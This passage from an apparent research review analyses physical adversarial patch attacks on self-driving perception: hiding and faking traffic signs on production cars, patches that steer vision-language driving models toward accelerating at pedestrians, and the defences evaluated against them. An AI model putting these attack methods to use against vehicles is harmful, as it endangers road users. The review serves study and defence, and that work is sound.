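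The controls weaken this result. The same flower without the adversarial pattern stopped the car in three of ten runs, and plain T-shirts did so in one. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference between five stops and three. The experiment supports the idea that a lasting signal matters more than a brief one, but it does not show that the optimised pattern was necessary.

### End-to-end and vision-language models

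End-to-end systems may lack the tracker that protects a conventional car from brief errors. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the best. They pasted a patch onto vehicles in recorded street scenes, covering half of each vehicle's box, and checked whether the chosen path would cause a collision.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
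|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |

The random patch had little effect, so the pattern caused nearly all of the increase. But the car never drove the chosen path. A real planner would get new images moments later and could correct itself, though errors can also grow once a car acts on them. In closed-loop attacks on driving models that reason in language, *ReasonBreak* (2026) found about three or four additional collisions, with large differences between models. It concluded that errors in a planned path do not fully predict what happens on the road. The paper does not describe these attacks as patches.

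*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language driving models with patches placed on a simulated bus shelter and a roadside billboard. The black-box attack used about 6,000 queries per patch. The models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 74% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without an attack. On average, the longest run of bad recommendations lasted six to eight frames, sampled half a second apart, so a system that waited for three to five frames to agree would not filter out such a run.

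The length of these runs is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of distance, which suggests that the patches failed beyond 30 metres. In the billboard test, the car travelled at 85 km/h, so it would cover 30 metres in 1.3 seconds, enough time for only about three sampled frames. The researchers counted recommendations, not collisions, so the figures do not show how often the car would have hit the pedestrian or the roadside barrier.

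## What happened when patches were tried on production cars?

Published patches for hiding traffic signs mostly failed on production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three such attacks on four car models and found an overall success rate of 6.7%. Printed images designed to make a car report a sign that isn't there have succeeded much more often, at rates of 73% on a Tesla and 97% on two cars of undisclosed brands. Part of the difference may come from the cars' software, which can keep a sign in memory long after the camera stops detecting it.

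### Thirty combinations, two successes

Earlier tests on production cars had each used a single car model. Wang and colleagues tested four, whose sign-recognition systems made up at least 33.2% of those sold in the United States in 2023. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs outdoors on sunny afternoons, driving towards each sign at 5 mph and repeating each test three times.

The researchers tested three attacks: RP2, the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues, and the attack by Jia and colleagues. They had no access to the cars' own detectors, so they built each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. This gave six patterns for each type of sign. The 30 combinations they report therefore correspond to five pairings of a car with a type of sign, so they did not test every car on both types.

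The attack worked all three times in 2 of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28. The average success rate was therefore 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for patches transferred to other models.

Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination of car and pattern. The true rate could be as high as 71% after three failures, or as low as 29% after three successes. But no combination gave a mixed result, and many would have if success varied randomly from run to run. The outcome seems to depend mainly on the car and the pattern, so the useful sample is 30 combinations rather than 90 runs. If those 30 were independent, the 95% range for the overall rate would be about 1% to 22%. They share cars and patterns, so the real uncertainty is greater, but the rate on these cars was almost certainly well below 51.6%.

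The low speed made hiding the sign harder by giving the detector more frames in which to find it. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, and a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 400 frames. At 45 mph, the same stretch takes 1.5 seconds and gives about 45 frames. A patch that fails at 5 mph because the detector finds the sign in a few of the 400 frames might work at 45 mph. Motion blur at higher speed could weaken the patch's pattern, but it would also make the sign harder to recognise. The 28 failures therefore do not show that these patches would fail at normal driving speeds.

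Wang and colleagues did not reveal which four cars they tested, and published a list of five models that includes one decoy. The secrecy protects drivers of the two vulnerable combinations, but outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same car or check whether a software update has changed the result. They also cannot tell whether any of the four cars share a supplier, which would make the sample less varied than it looks.

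### Spatial memorisation

A car may also continue to report a sign that is out of its camera's view. The researchers showed each car a sign for about a second and then removed it. Three of the four car models were still reporting it a minute later.

Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. The car keeps a detected sign in memory until it no longer needs to react to it, for example because it has driven past the sign's location. The trackers described in the previous section instead drop an object after a set number of missed frames. A memory tied to place suits road signs because they do not move. A stop sign should stay in the car's memory even if a lorry blocks the view of it or the car waits in a queue before reaching it.

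Hiding a sign is difficult because the car remembers a sign after one correct detection. The patch therefore has to work from the moment the camera could first recognise the sign until the car has passed it. If the attacker instead wants the car to report a false sign, one wrong detection can be enough.

Memory can also distort the tests. If a sign from the previous run is still in the car's memory, a hiding attack will appear to fail and an appearing attack will appear to succeed, whatever the patch does. Researchers therefore have to drive the car away and make sure its memory is clear before each new run.

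### From one detection to a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures of success for the whole sign-recognition system. Suppose that the car has n chances to detect a sign on its approach, and that the attack succeeds at chance i with probability pᵢ. If the chances are independent and the car remembers any sign it detects once, a hiding attack has to succeed every time:

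P(hiding succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time, so

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the detector has five chances to report a sign during the car's approach, one detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack or complete an appearing attack. A hiding attack that succeeds 80% of the time at each chance therefore has an overall success rate of 0.8⁵, or 33%. An appearing attack that succeeds only 20% of the time at each chance has an overall rate of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The two rates add up to 100% because in both cases the detector reports a sign 20% of the time at each chance, which gives the car a 67% chance of registering at least one.

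| Success at each of five chances | Hiding, whole approach | Appearing, whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.99% |
| 98% | 90% | over 99.99% |

To succeed in 90% of approaches, the hiding attack needs a success rate of about 98% at each chance, and the appearing attack needs about 37%. If both attacks have the same rates at each chance, hiding is never easier under these formulas. The hiding attack's overall success rate is a product of probabilities, so it cannot exceed the first one, p₁, while the appearing attack needs only one success, so its overall rate is at least p₁. The two overall rates are equal only in special cases, such as when the car has just one chance to see the sign.

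The formulas also change which hiding attacks look strong. A patch that works 60% of the time at each of five distances has the same average success rate as one that always works at three of the distances and never at the other two. But the first patch hides the sign for the whole approach 8% of the time, while the second never does.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated published attacks in this way, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. Five independent attempts, each with a 56.8% chance of success, would all succeed 5.9% of the time, so the drop doesn't require any unusual weakness in the patch.

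These results depend heavily on the assumption that the chances are independent. In practice they are not, because a detector's misses tend to cluster, as the previous section explained. If the five chances always succeeded or failed together, the overall rates in the worked example would be 80% for hiding and 20% for appearing, the opposite order from the formulas' results. Real approaches probably fall between these extremes.

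The number of detections needed to store a sign matters just as much. If the car had to detect the sign at any two of the five chances before storing it, the hiding attack in the example would succeed in 74% of approaches instead of 33%, because a single detection would no longer defeat it. The appearing attack's success rate would fall from 67% to 26%. A carmaker could make false signs harder to create by requiring more detections, but real signs would then be easier to hide.

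### Does memory explain the failures?

The formulas suggest one reason why patches had a 51.6% success rate in the original papers but 6.7% on the cars. Those papers mostly counted video frames, whereas a car test counts whole approaches. If a patch had to work four independent times to hide the sign, with a 51.6% chance each time, it would succeed in 7.1% of approaches, close to the rate on the cars.

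However, the results do not fit this model. If every combination had a 7% chance of success in each run, three successes in a row would be extremely rare, and about a fifth of the combinations would have succeeded at least once. Instead, two combinations worked in every run and the others never worked. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter too, so that most patterns fail to transfer to most cars. A car shows only whether it has registered the sign, not how often its detector found it, so this test cannot separate poor transfer from the effect of memory.

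UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, described the results in stronger terms. It announced in a press statement that stickers on signs could confuse self-driving vehicles and that the attacks could make non-existent signs appear. But the researchers tried only hiding attacks on the four cars. Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said in the statement that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". That conclusion follows from the formulas, not from a test on the cars. The statement also mentions emergency braking and speeding, but the experiment measured only whether the cars recognized the signs.

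### Generated pictures on a Tesla

Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) tested false signs directly in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*. They asked text-to-image generators for stop signs with the wrong features, such as a blue sign, a square one, or one with the word "hello" on it. Detectors often still reported a stop sign. These images are not strictly adversarial patches, because nobody optimised them against a detector.

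The researchers chose 11 images that had scored well on public detectors, especially YOLOv5, which had been the hardest to fool. They printed the images on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. A stop sign appeared on the driver's screen for eight of the 11 images (73%).

With so few images, the 95% range is 39% to 94%. The images were also selected, and a random set of generated images would probably do worse. Sato and colleagues found that the images worked less reliably at different distances and concluded that they might not pose an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

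The researchers argued that the detections could not be a coincidence, because the successful images included blue, purple and green ones that did not resemble a real stop sign. This is reasonable, but they did not report showing the car other colourful boards of the same size. That control would show whether the car responds to hidden features in the generated images or accepts almost any sign-like board. The second fault is more ordinary, and the remedy depends on which one the car has.

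It is also unclear how many people would take the printed images for stop signs. In a survey of 82 people, 7% saw a stop sign in images whose text had been changed. But only 65% saw one in photographs of real stop signs, so the participants seem to have answered cautiously or misunderstood the question. The survey did not specifically test the 11 images shown to the Tesla.

### DiffSign on two cars

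*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* combines generated pictures with optimisation. The attack, called DiffSign, adjusts the random starting point of an image generator and one of its text inputs until a detector reports the chosen sign. Its loss is

L = L_s + λ·L_d

The detection term, L_d, averages max(0, T − c)² over the boxes that best match the picture's position, where c is a box's score for the target sign and T is the detector's confidence threshold. If T is 0.5, a box scoring 0.2 contributes 0.09, and a box scoring 0.6 contributes nothing because the detector already reports it. L_s uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare the picture with a description of the disguise, such as a ghost painted on the sign. This steers the generator away from just writing "STOP". λ sets the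 balance between the two terms.

Image generators are trained on many pictures of stop signs but few of Chinese speed limit signs. For the speed limit signs, the researchers started from a picture of a real 5 km/h sign and had the generator replace the number with something else, such as a robot. In digital tests on YOLOv5, this raised the attack's success rate from 14.6% to 82.5%. Starting from a real sign also means the generated image may keep some of that sign's shape and colours.

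The team printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv5 reported the target sign:

| Target | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The researchers argued that spatial memorisation would raise the system-level success rate to 100%, even at night. If each chance succeeds independently 47.8% of the time, the formula for appearing attacks gives a 96% probability of at least one success in five chances, and more with additional chances. But the night-time failures were concentrated at longer distances, so the car might not register the false stop sign until it was close.

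They then drove two production cars past the posters, ten times per scenario, on a sunny afternoon. One car could not recognise stop signs, so the main target was the 5 km/h limit. On another car, they also tried to imitate a "children crossing" warning. They placed the posters straight ahead or to the side, and an observer in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they moved the car away and cleared its memory.

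The false sign appeared in 97% of runs. If that means 29 successes in 30 runs, the true rate would be above about 80%. This is much stronger evidence than the Tesla test that a false sign can appear reliably as a car drives past. It also shows that an attack built on a public model can transfer to a production car, since the team had no access to either car's detector.

The optimisation's effect on these cars is less certain. In digital tests against YOLOv5, removing the detection term cut success to 0.3% for speed limits and 0.9% for stop signs, so the term was essential there, but the car tests included no pictures made without it. A poster with the shape and colours of a speed limit sign and a harmless drawing in the middle might also fool a car, especially as the Tesla had accepted unoptimised pictures.

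People were less easily fooled than the cars. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought DiffSign's images contained a real sign of the target type, compared with 90% for genuine signs. But only 41% thought the images looked like something they might see in daily life, so most of them would probably look odd at the roadside.

### Comparing hiding with appearing

The higher success rates for false signs are consistent with spatial memorisation, but they do not prove that it is the cause. The three studies used different cars, signs and methods for making the pattern, and none tried hiding and appearing attacks on the same car under the same conditions. A fairer test would try both attacks under the same conditions on a car with spatial memorisation and on one without it. If memorisation is the main cause, the gap between the two attacks' success rates should be much smaller on the car without it.

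The three studies are also less independent than they seem, because Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen of UC Irvine co-wrote all of them. Their experience probably improved the tests. The DiffSign team, for example, cleared the cars' memory between runs. But no outside group has yet repeated any of these results on the same cars, and doing so is difficult because the car models in two of the studies are unnamed.

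In both appearing tests, success meant that an icon appeared on a display. Some cars only show the speed limit to the driver, while others can use it to adjust their speed, so the same icon may have very different consequences. The 100% stopping rate for DiffSign in the previous section came from a simulator, not from these cars.

### Other attacks and the manufacturers

Researchers had fooled a production car's vision system before these sign tests. Schneier (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, quotes a team that used small, unobtrusive stickers on the road to steer a Tesla into the oncoming lane. The stickers misled the car's lane recognition, not an object detector. The same team had gained full control of the car's driving computer, which could give an attacker direct access to the models. The attack would then not have to transfer from another model, the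 step at which most of the hiding patches may have failed.

A newer method projects the pattern onto the sign instead of printing it. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) placed a printed transparent film in front of an infrared torch. The projected pattern is invisible to people but visible to a camera without an infrared filter. The equipment cost less than $50, and the attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases under some conditions, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. These rates do not show how a production car's software would respond. The researchers designed the patterns on the assumption that an attacker could obtain the recognition model's output probabilities, for example through a debugging interface.

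Zimmer and colleagues reported their findings to Mercedes, Tesla, the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, and the camera-sensor makers Sony and OnSemi. An infrared filter would block this kind of pattern, though not one printed in visible ink. The researchers noted that many carmakers leave the filter out because it adds cost and makes the camera less useful in low light.

Sato and colleagues told Tesla about their results before publishing, and the DiffSign team hid the brands of its two cars as part of its disclosure process. None of the companies appears to have responded publicly to these findings, so it is unknown whether any has changed its software or whether the patterns that worked would still fool the same models.

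## Which defences hold, and against patches of what size?

No published defence protects a detector against every patch. The best filters that find and mask patches restore much of a detector's accuracy, but an attacker who knows the filter can often get past it. Retraining a detector on patched images helps mainly against patches like those it was trained on. Defences with mathematical proofs hold even against attacks that nobody has tried, but their guarantees are narrow. ObjectSeeker, for example, guarantees detection of only 12% to 23% of the objects in standard test sets when a patch covering 1% of the image may sit on the object.

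The hardest fair test of a defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises the patch using gradients that account for both the defence and the detector. If the defence filters out busy textures, for example, the optimisation will tend to produce a smooth patch.

### Finding and masking the patch

A typical masking defence has four steps:

1. Scan the image for a region that looks like a patch.
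2. Turn that region into a mask, often by completing it to a regular shape.
3. Fill the masked area with black or with plausible background.
4. Run the ordinary detector on the repaired image.

These defences differ mainly in how they find the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine of them, using 13 attacks on 11 detectors. It used 94 patches, built with full access to the detectors and pasted into images from INRIA and COCO. The table gives average precision for detecting people. The lowest figure is for the worst combination of attack and detector.

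| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | Areas unlike ordinary images | 76.5% | 55.8% | Weakened |
| PAD | Areas that do not fit the scene | 76.1% | 41.0% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training | 75.9% | 46.9% | Weakened |
| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% | Weakened |
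| Adyolo | Patches like those in its training | 63.1% | 26.6% | Weakened |
| SAC | Patches like those in its training | 60.9% | 20.6% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Pixel values that are hard to predict | 58.9% | 19.0% | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the detector | 56.7% | 6.4% | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | Areas unlike ordinary images | 56.2% | 12.0% | Relatively robust |

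The three defences with the lowest averages were among those that held up best under adaptive attack. PAD did well both on average and under adaptive attack, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels over 400 metres.

PAD and DIFFender resist attack because they make a successful patch harder to compute. PAD relies on a large segmentation model that makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and DIFFender's output is partly random. This does not show that no successful patch exists. Jedi and Zmask instead look for properties that the researchers believe a patch needs in order to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

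Some earlier papers rated defences by how accurately they located the patch. The researchers rejected this measure because NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. For one natural-looking patch, the overlap between the mask and the real patch was 35% with NAPGuard and 13% with NutNet, yet average precision was 74.0% with NAPGuard and 81.3% with NutNet.

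Two masks can have the same IoU with a patch but remove different amounts of it. A mask that covers exactly half of a patch and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a mask that covers the whole patch and an equal area of background, but only the larger mask removes the whole pattern. However, a large mask can also erase the person. When the researchers photographed 30 printed patches, PAD fell behind several other defences because it often mistook people for patches.

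Larger patches were easier to find, but the defences worked less well against them, probably because the mask hides part of the person, just as a plain patch of the same size would.

The number of patches mattered less. NutNet kept YOLOv3's AP at 87.4% against one T-SEA patch and at 82.1% against three. The type of patch mattered far more for defences that learn from examples. SAC left AP at only 4.2% against the patches from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. Retraining SAC on the new collection raised this to 71.3%, although the collection's training images did not include that kind of patch. The same retraining raised AP with Adyolo only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

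Natural-looking patches also got past many filters, but they did less damage. With no defence, AP was above 71% for two natural-looking patches, compared with 34% to 44% for three conventional ones. *DisPatch* instead regenerates the image with a diffusion model. The paper notes that its generator and detectors were both trained on COCO, so regeneration can improve detection by making images look more like COCO. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from removing the patch.

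### Retraining on patched images

In adversarial training, the defender pastes patches onto objects in the training images and keeps the correct labels, so that the detector learns to find the objects anyway. But the attacker can then build a new patch against the retrained detector.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, alternated between attacking a detector and retraining it. They built a patch against YOLOv10, retrained the detector with that patch on about a quarter of the people in the training images, built another patch against the retrained detector, and continued for five rounds of retraining. In the simplest version, each round used only the newest patch. In other versions, they built three patches per round, kept all the earlier patches in the training set, or did both.

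The tests used new patches half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box, pasted onto about half of the people in COCO images and sometimes onto other parts of the scene. Without patches, AP was 59%, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Plain grey patches lowered it to 52%. In the simplest version, adversarial patches lowered it by another 10 points on average and by up to 16. The drop was probably larger for people with a patch, since about half had none.

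Every retrained detector did better than the original against the first round's patches. But detectors trained on only the three newest patches became worse at handling patches from the previous round. Keeping the old patches in training solved this problem. New patches built against the retrained detectors still did more harm than grey patches, so retraining recovered only part of the lost performance.

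The version that used three patches per round and kept all earlier ones had the best scores, but its later patches may also have been weaker. On 21 detectors without this training, several of them did less damage than patches from the version that used one per round.

Retraining lowered AP on clean images by at most about one point. The patches in training were 75% to 90% as wide as the person's shorter side, compared with 50% in the tests, so the remaining weakness was not due to larger test patches. Bayer and colleagues acknowledged that this mismatch could have affected the results. Building a patch took them about 3.5 hours on one graphics card, while each retraining needed 100 passes through COCO's training images.

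### Changing the detector in every frame

AdROD, the defence that Wu and colleagues tested on a simulated car, runs ten different detectors on every frame. A small network creates them anew each time by turning random numbers into slight changes to the original detector's weights, so an attacker cannot know in advance which ten will run. The software also shuffles the image's pixels within 4-by-4 blocks, in a different order for each detector. AdROD uses no patches in training.

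A patch usually fools some of the ten and not others. AdROD therefore keeps confident detections, plus a few uncertain ones on which the detectors disagree most, and merges these with the original detector's output. The table compares it with SAC and with a detector trained on patched stop signs. It gives the success rate of patches that Wu and colleagues built against the undefended YOLOv5 and added digitally:

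| Target and attack | No defence | SAC | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign, Jia and colleagues | 85.1% | 85.1% | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 63.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 12.4% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 13.1% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
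| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3% | 64.4% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Training on stop-sign patches worked best for stop signs but gave almost no protection against patches on people. SAC worked well against the square patches on people, but its results for stop signs were the same as with no defence, so it probably found none of those patches. AdROD had the most consistent results, though patch size still mattered. A smaller patch by the traffic light succeeded against it in 9.6% of frames, less than half the rate of the wide patch.

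In the outdoor test with a printed SysAdv patch, AdROD cut the attack's average success rate to 2.5%. On recordings from an independently run vehicle security challenge, it cut the success rate from 76% to 31% for one patch and from 72% to 22% for another. These challenge results are rough because they appear to come from samples of only 29 and 32 frames. On the simulated car, the version of AdROD that always runs all ten detectors prevented every missed stop at speeds up to 40 km/h.

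Running ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, this lowered the speed from 67 frames a second to 5.4. Another version runs all ten only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It averaged 13.9 frames a second under attack, but it cannot help if the patch hides the object from the start. On clean images, AdROD lowered mAP from 56.2% to 54.1%.

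Wu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks on stop signs. The attacker knew everything except the random numbers for each frame, yet the success rate rose only from 19.5% with the ordinary patch to at most 25.7%. Some adaptive patches did worse than the ordinary one. An attacker who simulated ten detectors with full knowledge of the system succeeded in 16.9% of cases. Since that attacker could have used the ordinary patch instead, the optimiser had evidently not found the best available patch, and the true worst case may be well above 25.7%.

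AdROD also does not address appearing attacks. When the attacker covered the whole sign with a see-through pattern instead of a patch, all the defences performed worse once the pattern was more than 30% opaque.

### Larger patches and full outfits

Zhang and colleagues showed that a defence can fail when only the patch's size changes. They tested feature norm clipping (FNC), which limits unusually large values inside the detector and makes no assumption about patch size. With patches at their standard size, about 12% of a standing person's box, FNC kept Faster R-CNN's AP above 53% against every patch they tried, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector.

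At 1.5 times its original width, the patch covered about 26% of the box. Patches built without regard to FNC still left AP above 60%, but FNC no longer gave a significant benefit against an adaptive patch. A test at the standard size, or one with only non-adaptive patches, would not have revealed this failure.

Clothing covers even more of a person. Zhang and colleagues printed one shirt and pair of trousers with a pattern built on the undefended detector alone. For another set, they optimised the pattern against three models together: the undefended detector, one with FNC and one with adversarial training. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table gives the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN failed to place an adequate box on the wearer:

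| Defence | Clothes built on the undefended detector | Clothes built on three models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% |

IDBD, like Jedi, looks for areas with unpredictable pixels. The clothes built on three models beat each of the study's nine defences at least 64.8% of the time, although the optimisation included only two of those defences. SAC and NAPGuard gave the same results as the undefended detector for every set of clothes, which suggests that they did not recognise a whole outfit as a patch. Jedi's poor result also weakens the argument that Jedi is hard to evade because it targets a property every patch needs.

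The adversarially trained detector did best even though its training images contained faint noise rather than patches. The noise changed each pixel by at most 4 parts in 255. The detector resisted clothes built for the undefended detector almost completely, but clothes built specifically against it succeeded in 76.6% of frames.

### A proof by masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a given object, whereas an attack test can show only that the particular patches tried failed. The proof in *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) relies on masking parts of the image without first locating the patch.

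Suppose an image is 100 by 100 pixels. A person's box is 20 pixels wide and runs from row 20 to row 80, counting from the top. A 10-by-10-pixel patch (1% of the image) sits on the person's chest between rows 35 and 45. If the software blacks out everything above row 50, it removes the whole patch and leaves the lower half of the person. An ordinary detector may still recognise a person from that half. The attacker cannot influence this result, because none of the patch's pixels reach the detector.

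The patch's location is unknown, so the software tries many masks. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines and, for each line, blacks out one side and then the other. With 30 lines in each direction, this gives 120 masked images. If the patch is in a corner of the image far from the person, at least one mask removes it and leaves the whole person visible. But if the patch lies across the middle of the body, every mask that removes it also removes at least half of the person.

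The software then keeps every box from the original image and adds boxes from the masked images, unless they duplicate a box already found. An attacker could try to plant a false "person" box in the original image so that the software discards the correct one as a duplicate. The rule for duplicates limits this attack, because the software discards a box only if more than 60% of its area lies inside an original box of the same class.

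In the example, the box around the lower half of the person covers 20 × 30 = 600 pixels. A planted box could displace it only by covering more than 360 of those pixels, which is 30% of the person's 1,200. The final output would then still contain a "person" box over at least 30% of the person. In general, if the box B from a masked image extends partly outside the object, the share of the object that remains covered is more than

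(0.6 × area of B − area of B outside the object) / area of the object

Xiang and colleagues check every position that a patch of a given size could take. They certify an object only if, at every position, at least one mask removes the whole patch and produces a box for which this formula is above zero. The check needs no adversarial patches, because the masked image is the same whatever pattern the mask has removed.

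The guarantee is looser than the usual test for a detection. A box of the right class meets it by covering any part of the object, even if the box also covers the rest of the image. The check also needs the object's true box, so researchers can use it to evaluate a defence on labelled photographs, but a moving car cannot use it to determine whether detection of the pedestrian ahead is certified.

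### What the proofs cover

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), the earlier certified defence from the same group, can raise an alarm instead of finding the object. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where objects are. Each value in the second network depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of values. The software also sets negative values to zero, so a patch can at most erase the evidence for an object in the values it reaches and cannot cancel evidence from elsewhere.

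If the second network finds a cluster of evidence for an object where the detector has no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert. If only the detector finds an object, DetectorGuard accepts the detector's result. The proof guarantees that DetectorGuard will either detect part of a certified object or raise an alert.

Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences on the same detector, YOLOR, against one square patch covering 1% of the image. The last three columns give the share of all labelled objects that each defence certifies, depending on where the attacker may put the patch:

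| Defence and test set | AP on clean images | Far from the object | Close to it | On it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, no defence | 94.3% | – | – | – |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker, with class | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker, without class | 93.2% | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| COCO, no defence | 70.3% | – | – | – |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker, with class | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
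| COCO, ObjectSeeker, without class | 69.8% | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

DetectorGuard does not guarantee the class, so the rows without class give the fairer comparison. ObjectSeeker certifies more objects in every case, and both defences lower clean AP by less than two points. With another detector, based on a Swin transformer, ObjectSeeker certified 22.5% of VOC objects and 11.7% of COCO objects, including their class, against a patch on the object.

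DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 5.2% of clean VOC images and 2.4% of clean COCO images. At 20 frames a second, the 5.2% rate would produce about one false alert every second. A car would need a way to respond safely to alerts without braking each time.

ObjectSeeker's main drawback is its computing time. Wu and colleagues found that it took about 97 times as long as the plain detector, although Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames a second with eight graphics processors and other improvements. The 2025 comparison of defences and the 2026 AdROD study still used ObjectSeeker to represent certified defences.

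A certified defence can do worse against known attacks than an uncertified one. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that, with one T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, AP was 69.2% with the certified defence ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. In Wu and colleagues' test with patches in a fixed place on cars, the attack's success rate was 91.3% with or without ObjectSeeker. However, they counted a badly placed box as a success for the attacker, while ObjectSeeker's guarantee is met by a box over any part of the object.

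The certified share fell as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image when the patch could lie on the object, but barely changed when the patch had to stay off it. Small objects are a particular problem because 47% of all objects in COCO are smaller than the 1% patch, which could cover some of them completely.

The same problem arises on a road. In the 1,920 by 1,080 frame used earlier, a square patch covering 1% of the image is 144 pixels wide. A pedestrian 10 metres away is about 60 pixels wide and 170 tall, so the patch could hide 85% of the pedestrian. The 40 cm patch in that example covers only 0.08% of the frame at the same distance. Certificates for patches that small would be more relevant to pedestrians, but ObjectSeeker's single-patch results start at 1% of the image, and Xiang and colleagues report that DetectorGuard's original tests used a patch of 0.6%.

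A second patch also invalidates the original proof. If one patch is on a person's head and another is on their feet, blacking out one side of a line cannot remove both and leave the body visible. Xiang and colleagues therefore tried pairs of masks against two patches of 0.5% each. On 200 VOC images, 51.7% of objects passed with the patches far from the object, 24.6% with them close to it and 5.1% with them on it. These figures are estimates rather than full proofs because they checked only one in 2,500 possible pairs of positions.

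Neither proof covers appearing attacks. ObjectSeeker keeps every box that the detector finds in the original image, so a patch that makes the undefended detector report a false stop sign will do the same to the defended one.

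## Which safety claims about vehicles do the results undermine?

Shen and colleagues quote a 2017 paper's claim that there was "no need to worry about adversarial examples" in the object detectors of self-driving cars. They count this among the field's early beliefs that later work overturned, because two papers demonstrated physical attacks on detectors in 2018. The 2017 claim has been more accurate for whole vehicles than for detectors alone. Stop-sign attacks seldom made simulated cars miss a stop until researchers redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance, and patches meant to hide objects mostly failed on production cars.

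The evidence for other vehicle safety claims is mixed. High accuracy on ordinary images is weak evidence that a detector can resist patches, and robustness to faint image changes only partly extends to them. Keeping the detector's design secret makes it harder to hide objects from it, but has not stopped attackers from making it detect false signs. A second sensor seems to protect well against a pattern designed to fool the camera alone, but much less against one designed to fool the combined system.

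### Accuracy on ordinary images

Public leaderboards rank detectors by their accuracy on ordinary driving data. Ranking detectors this way implies that an accurate detector is a dependable one, though few researchers say so outright. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six highly ranked detectors from the leaderboard for nuScenes, a driving dataset. All six combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks changed only the camera images. The researchers had full access to each detector.

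One attack placed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road, 7 metres ahead of the car, to hide everything nearby. The other placed a patch 1 metre square on the back of a vehicle to hide only that vehicle. A detection counted if its score was at least 0.3.

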